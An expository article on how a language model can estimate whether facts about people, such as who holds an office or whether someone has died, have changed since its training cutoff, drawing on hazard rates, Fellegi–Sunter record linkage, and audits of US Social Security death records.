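Death rates for prominent people differ from the average, though. Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues (2022), in *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run*, followed 57,561 politicians from 11 rich democracies after their election. They divided the number who died each year by the number expected from national life tables for the same ages and sexes. In the most recent years, politicians in all 11 countries were less likely to die than other people of the same age and sex, with ratios of 0.45 in Italy, 0.56 in the United States and 0.84 in Switzerland.

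The American ratio would lower an 86-year-old man's yearly risk of death from 10% to about 6%. That is probably too low, since the ratio is an average over all ages and the health advantages of high status tend to shrink in very old age. Clarke and colleagues also note that researchers often learn of politicians' deaths from the news, and any death they miss makes the group look healthier than it is. Limiting follow-up to shorter periods, when fewer deaths would go unnoticed, did not remove the advantage.

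Fame may not protect performers in the same way. A study of 648 singers matched famous ones with less famous ones of the same sex, nationality and genre. The famous singers had a 33% higher risk of death, according to Epocrates' *Fame itself may increase mortality risk among professional singers* (2025), and died about four years earlier, according to BMJ Group's *European/US stars seem to die around 4 years earlier* (2025). A model can't multiply a life-table figure by 1.33, because the study compared famous singers with other singers, not with the general public. But it also shouldn't lower its estimate of a rock star's mortality risk as it would for a politician.

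A known illness can matter far more than age or profession. Suppose a model's training text includes a report that a man of 70 has a disease that kills half of patients within a year. If the death rate is constant, his chance of dying within 15 months is 58%, rather than the 2.9% given by the life table.

Seriously ill leaders can lose office before they die. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a leader in the year of death from a chronic illness was nearly four times as likely to be removed as a healthy one. Quadrupling the hazard rate less than quadruples the probability of a change. For an office with an average tenure of four years, it raises the chance of a change within 15 months from 27% to 71%. However, the researchers identified ill leaders from later obituaries. Leaders try to keep serious illness secret, so a model will often have only rumours, which justify a smaller increase.

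### Elections and term limits

Under a constant hazard rate, a sitting officeholder is equally likely to leave on any day, but elections concentrate departures on a few dates. The formula gives a 27% chance that a president with a fixed four-year term has left after 15 months, wherever in the term those months fall. If the 15 months began just after the president was sworn in, 27% is much too high, because only death, resignation or removal could have ended the term so soon. If the president's last permitted term ended three months ago, the chance is close to 100%.

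A better method is to separate the two kinds of change. Let *e* be the chance that a scheduled election or term limit has replaced the office-holder, and let λ cover everything unscheduled:

P(changed) = 1 − (1 − *e*) × exp(−λ*t*)

Suppose officeholders leave office outside elections at a rate of 5% per year. Over 15 months, the chance that an office changes hands is 6% if there is no election and 53% if there is one that the incumbent has an even chance of losing.

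Training data usually includes the date of the next election, because news reports mention it well in advance, but a model may not have today's date to compare it with. If questions arrive evenly from 6 to 24 months after the cutoff and an election was due at 12 months, two thirds of the questions come after the vote. A model without today's date should therefore multiply the incumbent's chance of defeat by two thirds to estimate the chance that the incumbent has already lost.

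It can take months after an election to settle who holds office. Sweden voted on September 13, 2026, and the left-wing bloc won 176 seats to 173 for the parties of the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. Four days later, The News International's *Sweden prime minister steps down after opposition wins parliamentary majority* (2026) reported that he had resigned and was no longer prime minister. But his opponent, Magdalena Andersson, failed to form a government, and on November 30 parliament confirmed Kristersson for a second term, as described by Cole (2026) in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. A model with training text up to October would probably have learned that he had lost the job, and it should have doubted this even though it was the newest information it had.

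Leaders can also leave between elections. Starmer resigned as British prime minister and Andy Burnham replaced him on July 20, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). Britain did not have to hold a general election until 2029, so a model using only the election calendar would have given a probability near 100% that Starmer was still prime minister.

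Even a term limit doesn't guarantee when a leader will leave office, because leaders sometimes change the limit. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite research showing that more than a quarter of leaders with a term limit extend their time in office anyway. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, a study of constitutional reform, found that removing term limits cut leaders' risk of losing office by over 40%. Leaders who can rewrite a constitution are probably secure already, so the reform may not cause the whole drop, but news that a president has abolished the limit is still a good reason to expect a longer stay.

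### Crises

Wars, revolutions and economic slumps can raise a hazard rate within days. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, at the start of a war. The authorities named his son Mojtaba as his successor on March 9, according to Fortune's *Iran's Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next supreme leader* (2026). Ali Khamenei was 86, according to Rediff's *Mojtaba, Ayatollah Khamenei's son, elected Iran's new Supreme Leader* (2026). In the American life table, a man of that age has a 13% chance of dying within 15 months. That estimate was reasonable before anyone expected a war, but it was much too low after the war began.

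Economic trouble has a weaker effect. *Economic growth and political survival* (Burke, 2011) found that in 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, faster growth made leaders more likely to keep their jobs, in both democracies and autocracies. Political instability can itself damage an economy, so Burke used changes in growth that leaders didn't cause, such as those due to rainfall and commodity prices. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimates, a fall of ten percentage points in growth, which is a severe slump, goes with about a 26% higher risk of removal. For an office whose holders last four years on average, that would raise the chance of a change within 15 months from 27% to about 33%.

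Long-run averages of leader turnover already include past crises. Of the 3,025 terms in office in the Archigos dataset, 577 ended irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations, and another 72 ended when a foreign state removed the leader. Foreign removals occurred at a rate of roughly 0.6% per year in office. A model therefore doesn't need to raise its estimated turnover rate for unforeseen wars if its training text shows no sign of trouble, but it should raise the rate if the last months of that text describe troops massing at a border or crowds outside the presidential palace.

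### Can models judge how quickly an answer changes?

All these calculations need a hazard rate, but most questions have no life table, so the model has to judge from the question itself how quickly the answer is likely to change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) built the RecencyQA dataset to test this. It contains 4,031 questions, each labelled with one of twelve classes for the expected time until its answer changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years or never.

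The dataset also separates 2,910 stationary questions, whose answers change at a steady pace, from 1,121 non-stationary ones, where the pace depends on circumstances. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary because the answer can change every hour during the Games and not at all between them. This is like the difference between a constant hazard rate and one that jumps, though the distinction can be hard to apply. Piryani and colleagues describe "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as typically stationary and slow to change, yet four people held that job between November 2021 and June 2023.

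Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, made most of the labels. The researchers took about 2,700 questions from three older datasets and had Llama write roughly 2,400 more about real events. Llama then classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Thirteen votes over 12 classes guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, although the paper says they guarantee a majority.

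Three other models, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, voted on whether each question was stationary. The researchers compared this vote with Llama's 13 answers:

| Llama's 13 answers | Vote: stationary | Vote: non-stationary |
|---|---|---|
| All the same class | stationary | question discarded |
| More than one class | non-stationary | non-stationary |

In the finished dataset, a question is labelled stationary if Llama gave the same answer 13 times, and non-stationary otherwise. The other models' vote only determined which questions were dropped. This is a weakness, because Llama might answer "a year" on some runs and "a few years" on others for a question whose answer changes at a steady pace. Some questions labelled non-stationary may just be hard for Llama.

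Llama also wrote a short context for each label, about 22 words on average, describing a situation in which that label would be right. The researchers checked the contexts by having Llama classify each question again with the context added.

Six graduate students then checked 240 of the questions, with three judging each one. Their majority choice matched the dataset's time class for 76% of questions, was one class away for 5%, and was at least two classes away for 19%. It matched the stationarity label for 78%, so most labels of both kinds are reasonable.

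Piryani and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with a few worked examples, and instructions to reason step by step. The best exact score was 52%, from Gemma 3 27B with worked examples. Qwen 2.5 72B came within one class most often, 81% of the time, when it reasoned step by step. These scores are better than they look, because people dispute the labels a quarter of the time and perfect agreement with them would not be a sensible goal. All six models are well behind the best current ones, and we can't tell from these results how those would do.

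A score that accepts neighbouring classes treats all one-class errors alike, though some are harmless and others serious. If a model's knowledge is 15 months old, confusing an answer that changes every hour with one that changes every few hours makes no difference, because the old answer is useless either way. Errors between the slower classes matter much more. If "a year", "a few years" and "many years" stand for average times between changes of 1, 3 and 15 years, the chances that an answer has changed after 15 months are 71%, 34% and 8%.

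Adding the context raised accuracy on non-stationary questions in 14 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Gemma's score with worked examples rose from 42% to 49%. Accuracy on stationary questions fell in only 5 of the 18 combinations, although the paper concludes that context often harms performance on them.

The researchers also gave Gemma the same non-stationary question in two contexts that called for different answers. With worked examples, it was right about 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but it was right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right in both 21% of the time. Gemma probably often gave the same class in both contexts, which could be right in only one.

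## How record linkage decides that two records describe one person

A model can use the elapsed time and a hazard rate to estimate the chance that someone has died since its training cutoff. A death notice is much stronger evidence, but only if it concerns the right person. Many people share a name, so the notice may be for someone else. Statistical offices faced this problem long before search engines existed, because they often have to find the same person in two files that share no identity number. They call this task record linkage.

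### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Most record linkage still follows a model that Fellegi and Sunter set out in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It takes one record from each file and compares them field by field, for example by surname, first name and year of birth. Each field has two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both records describe the same person. Misspellings, nicknames and changes of name keep it below 1.
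- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if the records describe different people. It is about one half for sex and tiny for a full date of birth.

If the field agrees, the likelihood ratio in favour of a match is *m*/*u*. If it disagrees, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Bayes' rule would multiply the ratios for all the fields, but it is easier to take logarithms and add them:

agreement weight = log₂(*m*/*u*)

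disagreement weight = log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*))

Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. If *m* is 0.99 for sex and *u* is 0.5, agreement adds one point and disagreement subtracts 5.6, so disagreement on sex is much stronger evidence against a match than agreement is for one. A missing field doesn't change the score.

Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence that two records describe one person than agreement on a common name. Suppose a share *p* of the population has a certain surname. If there are no errors, two records of one person both show that surname with probability *p*, and two records of different people both show it with probability *p*². The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/*p*, or 100 for a surname that one person in 100 has.

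Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. First names can break this assumption because they go in and out of fashion. Most women called Ethel are old, so adding the weights for agreement on "Ethel" and on an age of 95 partly counts the same evidence twice. Relatives break it too, since a father and son may share a surname, a first name and an address.

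The method classifies a pair of records as a link if its total weight is above an upper threshold and as a non-link if it is below a lower threshold. A person reviews the pairs in between. The user sets the thresholds by choosing how often the method may link records of different people and how often it may reject records of the same person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule leaves the fewest pairs for review at any given error rates.

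Even a tiny error rate can produce many false links because there are so many comparisons. Two files with 100,000 records each give 10 billion possible pairs. If one non-matching pair in a million passed the upper threshold, there would be about 10,000 false links and at most 100,000 true ones. In practice, software compares only records that already agree on something, such as a surname. This step is called blocking.

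Manual review can make the results very accurate when the records are good. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System* describes a study that linked British disease notifications to laboratory records without using patients' NHS numbers, then used those numbers to check the result. By that check, 2 of 1,068 links were wrong after manual review and 5 of 1,071 true pairs were missing. The records in those two links agreed on name, date of birth, sex and address, so the error was probably in the NHS number. Reviewers can also use information that the score leaves out. For *Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study*, reviewers searched patients' charts and compared the state where a death occurred with the states where the patient had lived or received treatment.

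### One notice, two surnames

Suppose a model's training data describes a retired teacher who was 70 at the training cutoff. Fifteen months later, the model retrieves a death notice with his first name and surname, an age that fits his date of birth, and the words "retired teacher".

In the American life table, a man of 70 has a 2.9% chance of dying within 15 months. If his country has 750,000 deaths in that time, each with one notice, a randomly chosen notice has a 0.029 / 750,000 chance of being his, or about 1 in 26 million. The base-2 logarithm of these prior odds is −24.6.

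The values of *m* and *u* below are illustrative. The *u* values are shares of the people who died.

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 0.98 | 0.01 | 98 | 6.6 |
| Rare surname | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 98,000 | 16.6 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 |
| Age | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| Occupation | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 5.3 |

With the common surname, the weights add up to 23.0. Adding the prior brings the total to −1.6, which means odds of about 1 to 3, or a 24% probability that the notice is about the teacher. With the rare surname, the total is 8.4, which means odds of more than 300 to 1, or a 99.7% probability.

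Counting notices gives the same answer. Among 750,000 deaths, we would expect 0.06 notices for other people who match on the common surname and the three other fields. For the teacher himself, we would expect about a third as many, 0.019, which is his 2.9% chance of dying times the chance that all four fields agree. With the rare surname, the expected number of other people's notices drops to 0.00006.

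Even a rare name can be weak evidence on its own. If the notice gave only the first name and the rare surname, the probability that it described the teacher would be 15%. If it also gave his age but called him a retired engineer, the probability would be 62%.

If the model accepts a notice at 99% probability and rejects it at 1%, the notice with the common surname, at 24%, falls between the thresholds, so the model should look for another detail, such as an exact date of birth. About one in 365 people of the right age shares the teacher's birthday, so a matching date would raise the probability to 99%.

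### How the US National Death Index finds candidates

The National Death Index is a database of deaths in the United States since 1979. Researchers check lists of people they studied against it to find out who has died. The National Center for Health Statistics, the government agency that runs it, does the same for its own health surveys. *The 1986-2000 National Health Interview Survey Linked Mortality Files* (2005) describes the agency's method.

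The index returned every death record that met at least one of seven criteria. One criterion was the same Social Security number, and another was the same first name, surname, and day and month of birth, regardless of birth year. The death of a John Smith born on May 4, 1920 was therefore a possible match for a John Smith born on May 4, 1960. The software also treated surnames that sound alike, such as Smith and Smyth, as the same. The agency submitted extra versions of many records. Someone listed as Beth was also searched for as Elizabeth, and a person with no recorded month of birth had twelve versions, one for each month.

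The search criteria were loose because even careful scoring can't recover a death record that the search missed. They produced many false candidates, sometimes several hundred for one person. Muennig, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *The general social survey-national death index*, submitted records for 33,091 people from an American social survey. The index returned at least one possible death record for 22,062 of them, and 1,200 for one person. The researchers concluded that only 9,285 people had died, fewer than half of those with a possible death record.

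### How the agency set its cut-off scores

The agency scored each candidate using weights of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is how common a value was among about 49 million death records. It then sorted the candidates into five classes, mainly by whether the Social Security numbers agreed, disagreed or were missing. It accepted every candidate in the best class, rejected every one in the worst, and used cut-off scores to decide which to accept in the other three.

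To choose the cut-offs, the agency ran the whole procedure on 12,699 people from an earlier study that had tracked who was alive and who had died. It wanted to classify the most people correctly, taking particular care not to declare living people dead, and settled on 47, 45 and 40. The procedure matched 3,322 of the 3,458 people who had died to the right death record. The search missed 74 deaths in the index, and another 53 had the right record but too low a score. The procedure also matched 49 of the 9,241 living people to someone else's death, and these 49 made up about 1.5% of everyone it declared dead.

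Those results depended heavily on the Social Security number. In the class where the number was missing and fewer than eight other fields matched, the procedure correctly identified only 60.5% of the dead. This class was also the most sensitive to the cut-off. In a test on people surveyed from 1988 to 1994, lowering every cut-off by four points raised total deaths by 5%, from 61,021 to 64,142, but nearly doubled deaths in this class, from 2,548 to 4,787. Raising every cut-off by four points reduced deaths in this class to 1,291. A model that reads death notices on the web usually also has no identity number and only a few fields to compare.

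The cut-offs went out of date because the calibration study dated from the 1980s and early 1990s, and from 2007 the main survey asked for only the last four digits of the Social Security number. The National Center for Health Statistics (2022) explains that it therefore replaced the classes with a Fellegi–Sunter model. It estimates *m* from pairs whose full Social Security numbers agree on at least eight of nine digits, since these almost certainly describe the same person. For most fields, it estimates *u* from pairs that share fewer than five digits. The value of *m* for surnames is lower for women because many change their name when they marry.

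The new method also estimates the prior odds from the data. It starts with a guess at how many candidate pairs are true matches, calculates a probability for each pair and adds these up to get a better guess. It repeats this until the number stops changing. The agency chooses the cut-off that gives the lowest sum of two error rates, the share of links that are wrong and the share of true matches it misses. For the main survey, the cut-off is a probability of 0.99, with estimated error rates of 2% and 1%. This rule weighs the two errors equally, which may suit population statistics, but telling someone that a living person is dead is usually worse than missing a death.

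The change made a large difference for Hispanic adults, whose death rate appeared to be 10% below that of similar non-Hispanic white adults with the old linkage and 37% below with the new one. The old method had linked a larger share of Hispanic participants to death records, and some of those records probably belonged to other people. According to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026), the latest release still begins by linking records with the same Social Security number, then runs the scoring on all the records, separately for men and women.

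In all these versions, anyone without an accepted match counts as alive. The agency warns that this is unreliable for people who would now be 100 or older, partly because the index doesn't include deaths abroad. A model should be similarly cautious if it searches for a very old person and finds no death notice.

### Records made years apart

Fellegi and Sunter allowed for people whose names had changed between two files, but they treated the probability of a change as fixed. A person is much more likely to have moved or changed jobs after ten years than after one. *Linking Temporal Records* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2011) accounts for elapsed time with two probabilities. Disagreement decay is the probability that a person's value for a field changes within a given time. Agreement decay is the probability that two different people share a value within that time. The method gives a field less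 weight as either probability rises.

Their example comes from a database of computer science papers. It contains a Xin Dong at a polytechnic institute in 1991, a Xin Luna Dong who moved from the University of Washington to AT&T, and a Dong Xin who moved from the University of Illinois to Microsoft. Two of Xin Luna Dong's records, five years apart, have a name similarity of 0.9 and an affiliation similarity of 0. With equal weights, the overall similarity is only 0.45. If 90% of researchers change affiliation within five years, the affiliation should have a weight of just 0.1. If 5% of pairs of different researchers share a name within that time, the name has a weight of 0.95:

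(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.95 + 0.1) = 0.81

This adjustment correctly joins her records, but it also makes every record in the example similar to the Xin Dong of 1991, so the method would merge all three people. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at the order of the records. A researcher may move from Washington to AT&T but is unlikely to alternate between Washington and Illinois for years, so records that show this pattern probably belong to two people.

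*A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (Robach, van der Pas and colleagues, 2024) uses a survival function, like the one for office-holders, for fields that can change, such as postal code. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant over time but can differ between people according to details such as age or number of children.

The retired teacher with the common surname is an example of how this affects a weight. Suppose the notice gives a town where one person in 500 lives, and people move away at a rate of 10% per year. Ignoring recording errors, *m* is then 0.88 after 15 months and 0.37 after ten years.

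| Town in the notice | Model's information is 15 months old | Model's information is ten years old |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | weight 8.8, probability 99% | weight 7.5, probability 98% |
| Different | weight −3.1, probability 4% | weight −0.7, probability 17% |

When two records were made ten years apart, a shared town is still strong evidence that they describe the same person, but a different town is very weak evidence that they don't. A model should therefore use an old address or job to help confirm an identity, but give little weight to a mismatch.

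### When the person is right but the information is old

A correct link can still lead to stale information. In *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, Chaudhary (2026) measured how quickly this happens using North Carolina voter registers, which give each voter a lasting identification number. Chaudhary built a file of households from the 2016 register, covering 3.6 million people in 60 counties, and compared it with later registers up to November 2026.

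After eight years, the file still contained the current address of 83.1% of the people who remained registered. But the household it listed at that address was exactly right in only 32.2% of those cases. Looking up each person's own 2016 record gave almost the same result, as the table shows.

| Years since 2016 | Current address found in the file | Person's 2016 household still exactly right | People who stayed | People who moved |
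|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | 67.1% | 73.2% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 44.9% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
| 8 | 83.1% | 32.9% | 42.2% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 18.5% |

Most of the decline came from changes in the households of people who had not moved, as other members died, left, arrived or reached voting age. The figure for movers stays near 20% partly because the study counts as correct anyone who lived alone in 2016 and now lives alone at a new address.

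A constant hazard rate fits the first four years well but not the later ones. At a constant rate, the two-year figure of 67% would fall to 45% after four years, which matches the actual figure. It would fall to 20% after eight years, but the actual figure was 33%. Some households are much more stable than others, and the unstable ones change early. The registers are also slow to record departures. Correcting for this delay lowers the two-year figure to between 54% and 59% but leaves the eight-year figure close to a third.

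Chaudhary also tested a Fellegi–Sunter matcher on names and addresses. Stricter thresholds improved its accuracy mainly by excluding people who had moved. Linking every person perfectly would have changed the share of correct households by only about 0.1 percentage points. Fresh data helped much more. At the eight-year mark, a file about ten months old was right for 80% of its matches. When a model has identified the right person but has old information, a new search will usually help more than further checks on the person's identity.

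A household's characteristics, as well as the age of the data, help predict whether it has changed. Predictions that used both the data's age and characteristics recorded in 2016 had Brier scores 16% to 19% lower than predictions from the data's age alone. As with the judges and ministers in the earlier example, old data deserves more confidence for some kinds of household than for others.

### What a model reading the web can use

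For *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, researchers linked deaths in media reports to official death records. They submitted each name to the National Death Index with a year of birth worked out from the reported age, then checked that the date and state of death agreed with the news. If the official date of death was more than four days after the reported injury, they accepted the match only when they found an article giving the later date. A model can follow the same steps, using the name to find candidates and the other details to choose between them.

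One incompatible detail can rule out a candidate match. In *Spatio-Temporal Linkage over Location-Enhanced Services*, Basık, Gedik and colleagues (2018) linked users of different online services by where and when they were active. They call two events an "alibi" if one person could not have travelled between them in the time available. If a notice says that a politician died in Leeds on Tuesday, but she gave a live interview in Toronto on Wednesday, the notice is wrong or about someone else. Basık and colleagues suggest tolerating a few alibis when the data contain errors. A model should also check that the interview was live before relying on it.

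Namesakes also become more or less prominent over time. *Same but Different* (2018) gives the example of "Ronaldo", which is likely to mean one footballer in an article from the 1990s and another in an article today. *On the Temporality of Priors in Entity Linking* (2021) compared copies of Wikipedia from different years and found that the probability of a name referring to a particular person or thing changes. Some people in the news will have been unknown when a model was trained. *TempEL*, by Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues (2023), introduced a test for this problem built from yearly copies of Wikipedia between 2013 and 2022, including entries for people and things that were not in earlier copies. A model that knows of only one famous person with a certain name should allow that another may have become famous since its cutoff.

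A job title such as "prime minister of Britain" identifies exactly one person at a time, but that person can change. If a report says the prime minister has died, and someone new has taken office since the training cutoff, the report is not about the prime minister named in the model's training text. The model has to establish who held the office on the date of the report before it decides whom the news is about.

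A model mainly lacks measured values of *m* and *u*. The National Center for Health Statistics can estimate them because it has millions of records with the same fields, and Social Security numbers to show which pairs are true matches. Web pages have no fixed structure. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (Christophides, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2020) notes that even among public datasets designed to be linked, only about 100 of roughly 700 vocabularies for describing things appear in more than one dataset. A death notice may give an age, a nickname and a football club, but nobody has measured how often families mention the person's football club in these notices.

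The model also has no complete file to search. A search engine does the blocking, and it may rank a famous person's pages so highly that an ordinary namesake never appears. Finding only one John Smith in the results is therefore weak evidence that only one fits. A rough estimate of how many people share the name, age and occupation is a better guide. Because that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the model should keep its two thresholds far apart. For the teacher with the common surname, a tenth as many namesakes would raise the probability from 24% to 76%, and ten times as many would lower it to 3%. Even 76% would be too low to justify telling his family that he had died.

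## What audits of death registries and voter rolls found

Even a death record for the right person can be false, because clerks mistype numbers and banks or relatives send in mistaken reports. Any given list also misses many deaths, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that someone is alive. Auditors and medical researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly in the United States.

Much of the evidence concerns the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits. Its main database, the Numident, lists everyone who has received a Social Security number. The agency copies deaths from it into the Death Master File, which it shares with other parts of government. Banks and other companies can buy a shorter version. A false death entry can therefore close someone's bank account or delay a tax refund, as well as stop a pension.

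### Living people recorded as dead

The Social Security Administration added 5.6 million deaths to the Numident in 2025 and found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were false, according to *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

The auditors describe two causes of false death records. Sometimes an employee enters a genuine death report under the wrong Social Security number, which marks a stranger as dead. Other times the report itself is false, and it may come from a relative, a bank, another government agency or the person who manages someone's benefits. The agency can't tell which cause is more common. The auditors examined 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries who had a false death record between 2020 and 2024, and in 78 cases staff had not properly documented why they had recorded or removed the death.

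The true number of errors is probably higher than 12,504, because the agency can count only the ones it discovers. According to SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026), the agency "subsequently determined" that these records were wrong. A pensioner notices quickly when the payments stop, but a healthy 30-year-old might not find out until a bank refuses a loan, possibly years later.

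The 5.6 million deaths also need explaining, since far fewer Americans die in a year. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) says the agency normally receives just over three million death reports a year, of which less than a third of 1% are wrong. The audit doesn't explain the increase, but *What's Going on with SSA's "Death Master File"?* (2025), by the fraud-detection company SentiLink, suggests a reason. SentiLink examined updates to the file in March and April 2025 and found large batches of people who would have been over 120 and had apparently died before the agency kept electronic records.

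NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed 'Major Cleanup' of Social Security Records* (2025) reports that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older had now been marked as dead. That is more than twice the number of deaths the Social Security Administration says it posted in the whole year, so the two figures must measure different things.

If old deaths account for the extra 2.6 million entries, 0.22% is too low an error rate for ordinary death reports, because a record saying that someone born in 1890 has died is almost never wrong. The 12,504 errors would then fall among about three million ordinary reports, an error rate of 0.42%. A model checking on someone who was alive at its training cutoff should use the higher figure.

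### The chance that a living person is recorded as dead

A living person's chance of being wrongly recorded as dead in a given year is much smaller than either of these percentages. By early 2023, the agency had issued about 531 million Social Security numbers and had death records for about 137 million people, according to SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023). Another 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no death record, though nearly all of them must be dead. Excluding both groups leaves about 375 million people. If 12,504 of them were falsely recorded as dead in a year, the chance for each was about 1 in 30,000.

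The same 12,504 mistakes give an error rate of 1 in 450 if we divide by recorded deaths, or 1 in 30,000 if we divide by living people. A model that has found a death record should use the first rate. Using the second would underestimate the chance that the record is wrong by a factor of about 67.

### False deaths entered on purpose

Some of the false records in 2025 were deliberate. *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead* (Weissert and Hussein, 2025) cited two anonymous officials who said the government was doing this to make the immigrants leave the country. It is hard to work legally or use a bank without a valid Social Security number.

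In a statement quoted in a letter to the Senate from SSA OIG (2025), the agency later confirmed that it had added 6,231 people to its death records in April at the direction of Leland Dudek, then its acting commissioner. The Department of Homeland Security had supplied the names and said that these people's permission to stay had ended. In an internal email released by Democracy Forward (2025), a legal advocacy group, Dudek ordered staff to rename the Death Master File the "Ineligible Master File" and add people identified by law enforcement. The agency says it reversed the false death entries in early June.

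In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), senators complained that the inspector general had simply accepted the agency's account. But outside evidence supports the central claim. SentiLink found more than 6,000 unusually young people listed in the public file as having died on April 8, 2025. It checked a sample, could not confirm any of the deaths, and found that at least one person had been alive several days later.

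In June 2026, a former official described a plan to mark 2.7 million living people as dead. The agency's new commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that it had added no living people to the file since he arrived, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). His statement doesn't contradict the evidence about April 2025, when Dudek was in charge. A model that read only the headline could easily conclude that the episode never happened.

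It is unclear from the audit whether the 12,504 errors include these 6,231 people. If they do, there were only 6,273 ordinary mistakes, or about 0.2% of three million reports. An average error rate can also be misleading, because the deliberate false entries all fell on one date. Three million deaths a year is about 8,200 a day, so until the agency removed the false entries, they would have made up more than 40% of all deaths dated April 8.

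### Deaths with no record

Missing deaths far outnumber false ones. SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015) found 6.5 million people in the Numident aged 112 or older with no recorded death. At the time, only 35 people that old were known to be alive worldwide.

The 2023 audit widened the search to everyone born in 1920 or earlier and found 18.9 million people with no recorded death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or over were living in the United States. Even if all 86,000 were on that list, more than 99.5% of the people on it would be dead. Most had probably died decades earlier, before electronic reporting. For about three million, the agency could have found the death in its own files or in data from other agencies. Some had two Social Security numbers, for example, and staff had recorded the death under only one.

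Few of these gaps cost the agency money, since it was paying benefits to only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million. It declined to fill them in, partly because of the cost and partly because a bulk update might record living people as dead. Government Executive's *How Many 112-Year-Olds Are Still Living, According to SSA?* (2015) describes the agency giving similar reasons that year.

Signs of life can also be false. The 2015 audit found 71 cases in which someone had reported earnings of more than $1,000 under the Social Security number of a person recorded as over 112. In 34 of them, somebody seemed to be using a dead person's name and number to get work. In the other 37, the number belonged to the worker, but the recorded date of birth was wrong.

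Some deaths were in the Numident but missing from the file that other agencies receive. A 2016 review found 8.7 million of these. SSA OIG's *Follow-up Review of Numident Death Information Not Included* (2024) reports that the agency had since added about 7.7 million, but was still leaving out 941,383 because it feared that some of the people might be alive. The auditors disagreed with its reasons for nearly all of these exclusions:

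| Reason for leaving out the death | People |
|---|---|
| The person had more than one Social Security number | 455,223 |
| A relative who received survivors' benefits had the same first name or a different surname | 262,182 |
| Part of the date of death was missing or illegible | 198,129 |

In one case, a man died in 1962 and his son received survivors' benefits for ten years. They shared a first name, so the agency left the father out in case it had confused them. That is a sensible precaution for a recent death, but the agency had already checked that the father was dead before paying his son. The auditors also noted that most of the excluded people were born before 1940 and had shown no sign of activity for decades.

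Checks on new death reports have the same drawback. American states sent the agency about 13.7 million reports between November 2018 and October 2022, and its software accepted about 12.2 million, according to SSA OIG's *State Death Report Discrepancies Led to $327M in Improper Payments* (2025). The full audit by SSA OIG (2025) found that the checks had stopped about 773,000 incorrect or duplicate reports, but had also wrongly rejected about 702,000 containing valid information, almost half of all rejections. The agency later paid over $327 million to about 16,000 people who had died.

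### How well different sources record deaths

A registry that is missing records from the 1950s may still capture recent deaths reliably. Sohn, Arnold and colleagues (2006) tested recent coverage in *Accuracy and completeness of mortality data in the Department of Veterans Affairs*. For a random sample of 2,998 American veterans, they compared four sources of mortality data with the National Death Index, which is built from official death certificates. According to the index, 292 of the veterans had died between 1999 and 2002.

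The researchers measured each source's sensitivity (the share of true deaths it contains) and positive predictive value (the share of its recorded deaths that are true). The last column in the table, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that a veteran with no death record in the source had died.

| Source | True deaths found | False deaths | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Dead despite having no record |
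|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security death file | 269 | 3 | 92.1% | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| Medicare records | 243 | 3 | 83.2% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Veterans' benefits death file | 226 | 3 | 77.4% | 98.7% | 2.4% |
| Veterans' hospital records | 35 | 0 | 12.0% | 100% | 8.7% |
| All four combined | 287 | 5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The hospital records were almost useless for showing that a veteran was alive. A veteran picked at random had a 9.7% chance of having died, and finding no death in the records lowered this only to 8.7%. Every death in the records was real, but the records missed most deaths because they covered only people who died in a veterans' hospital or soon after leaving one.

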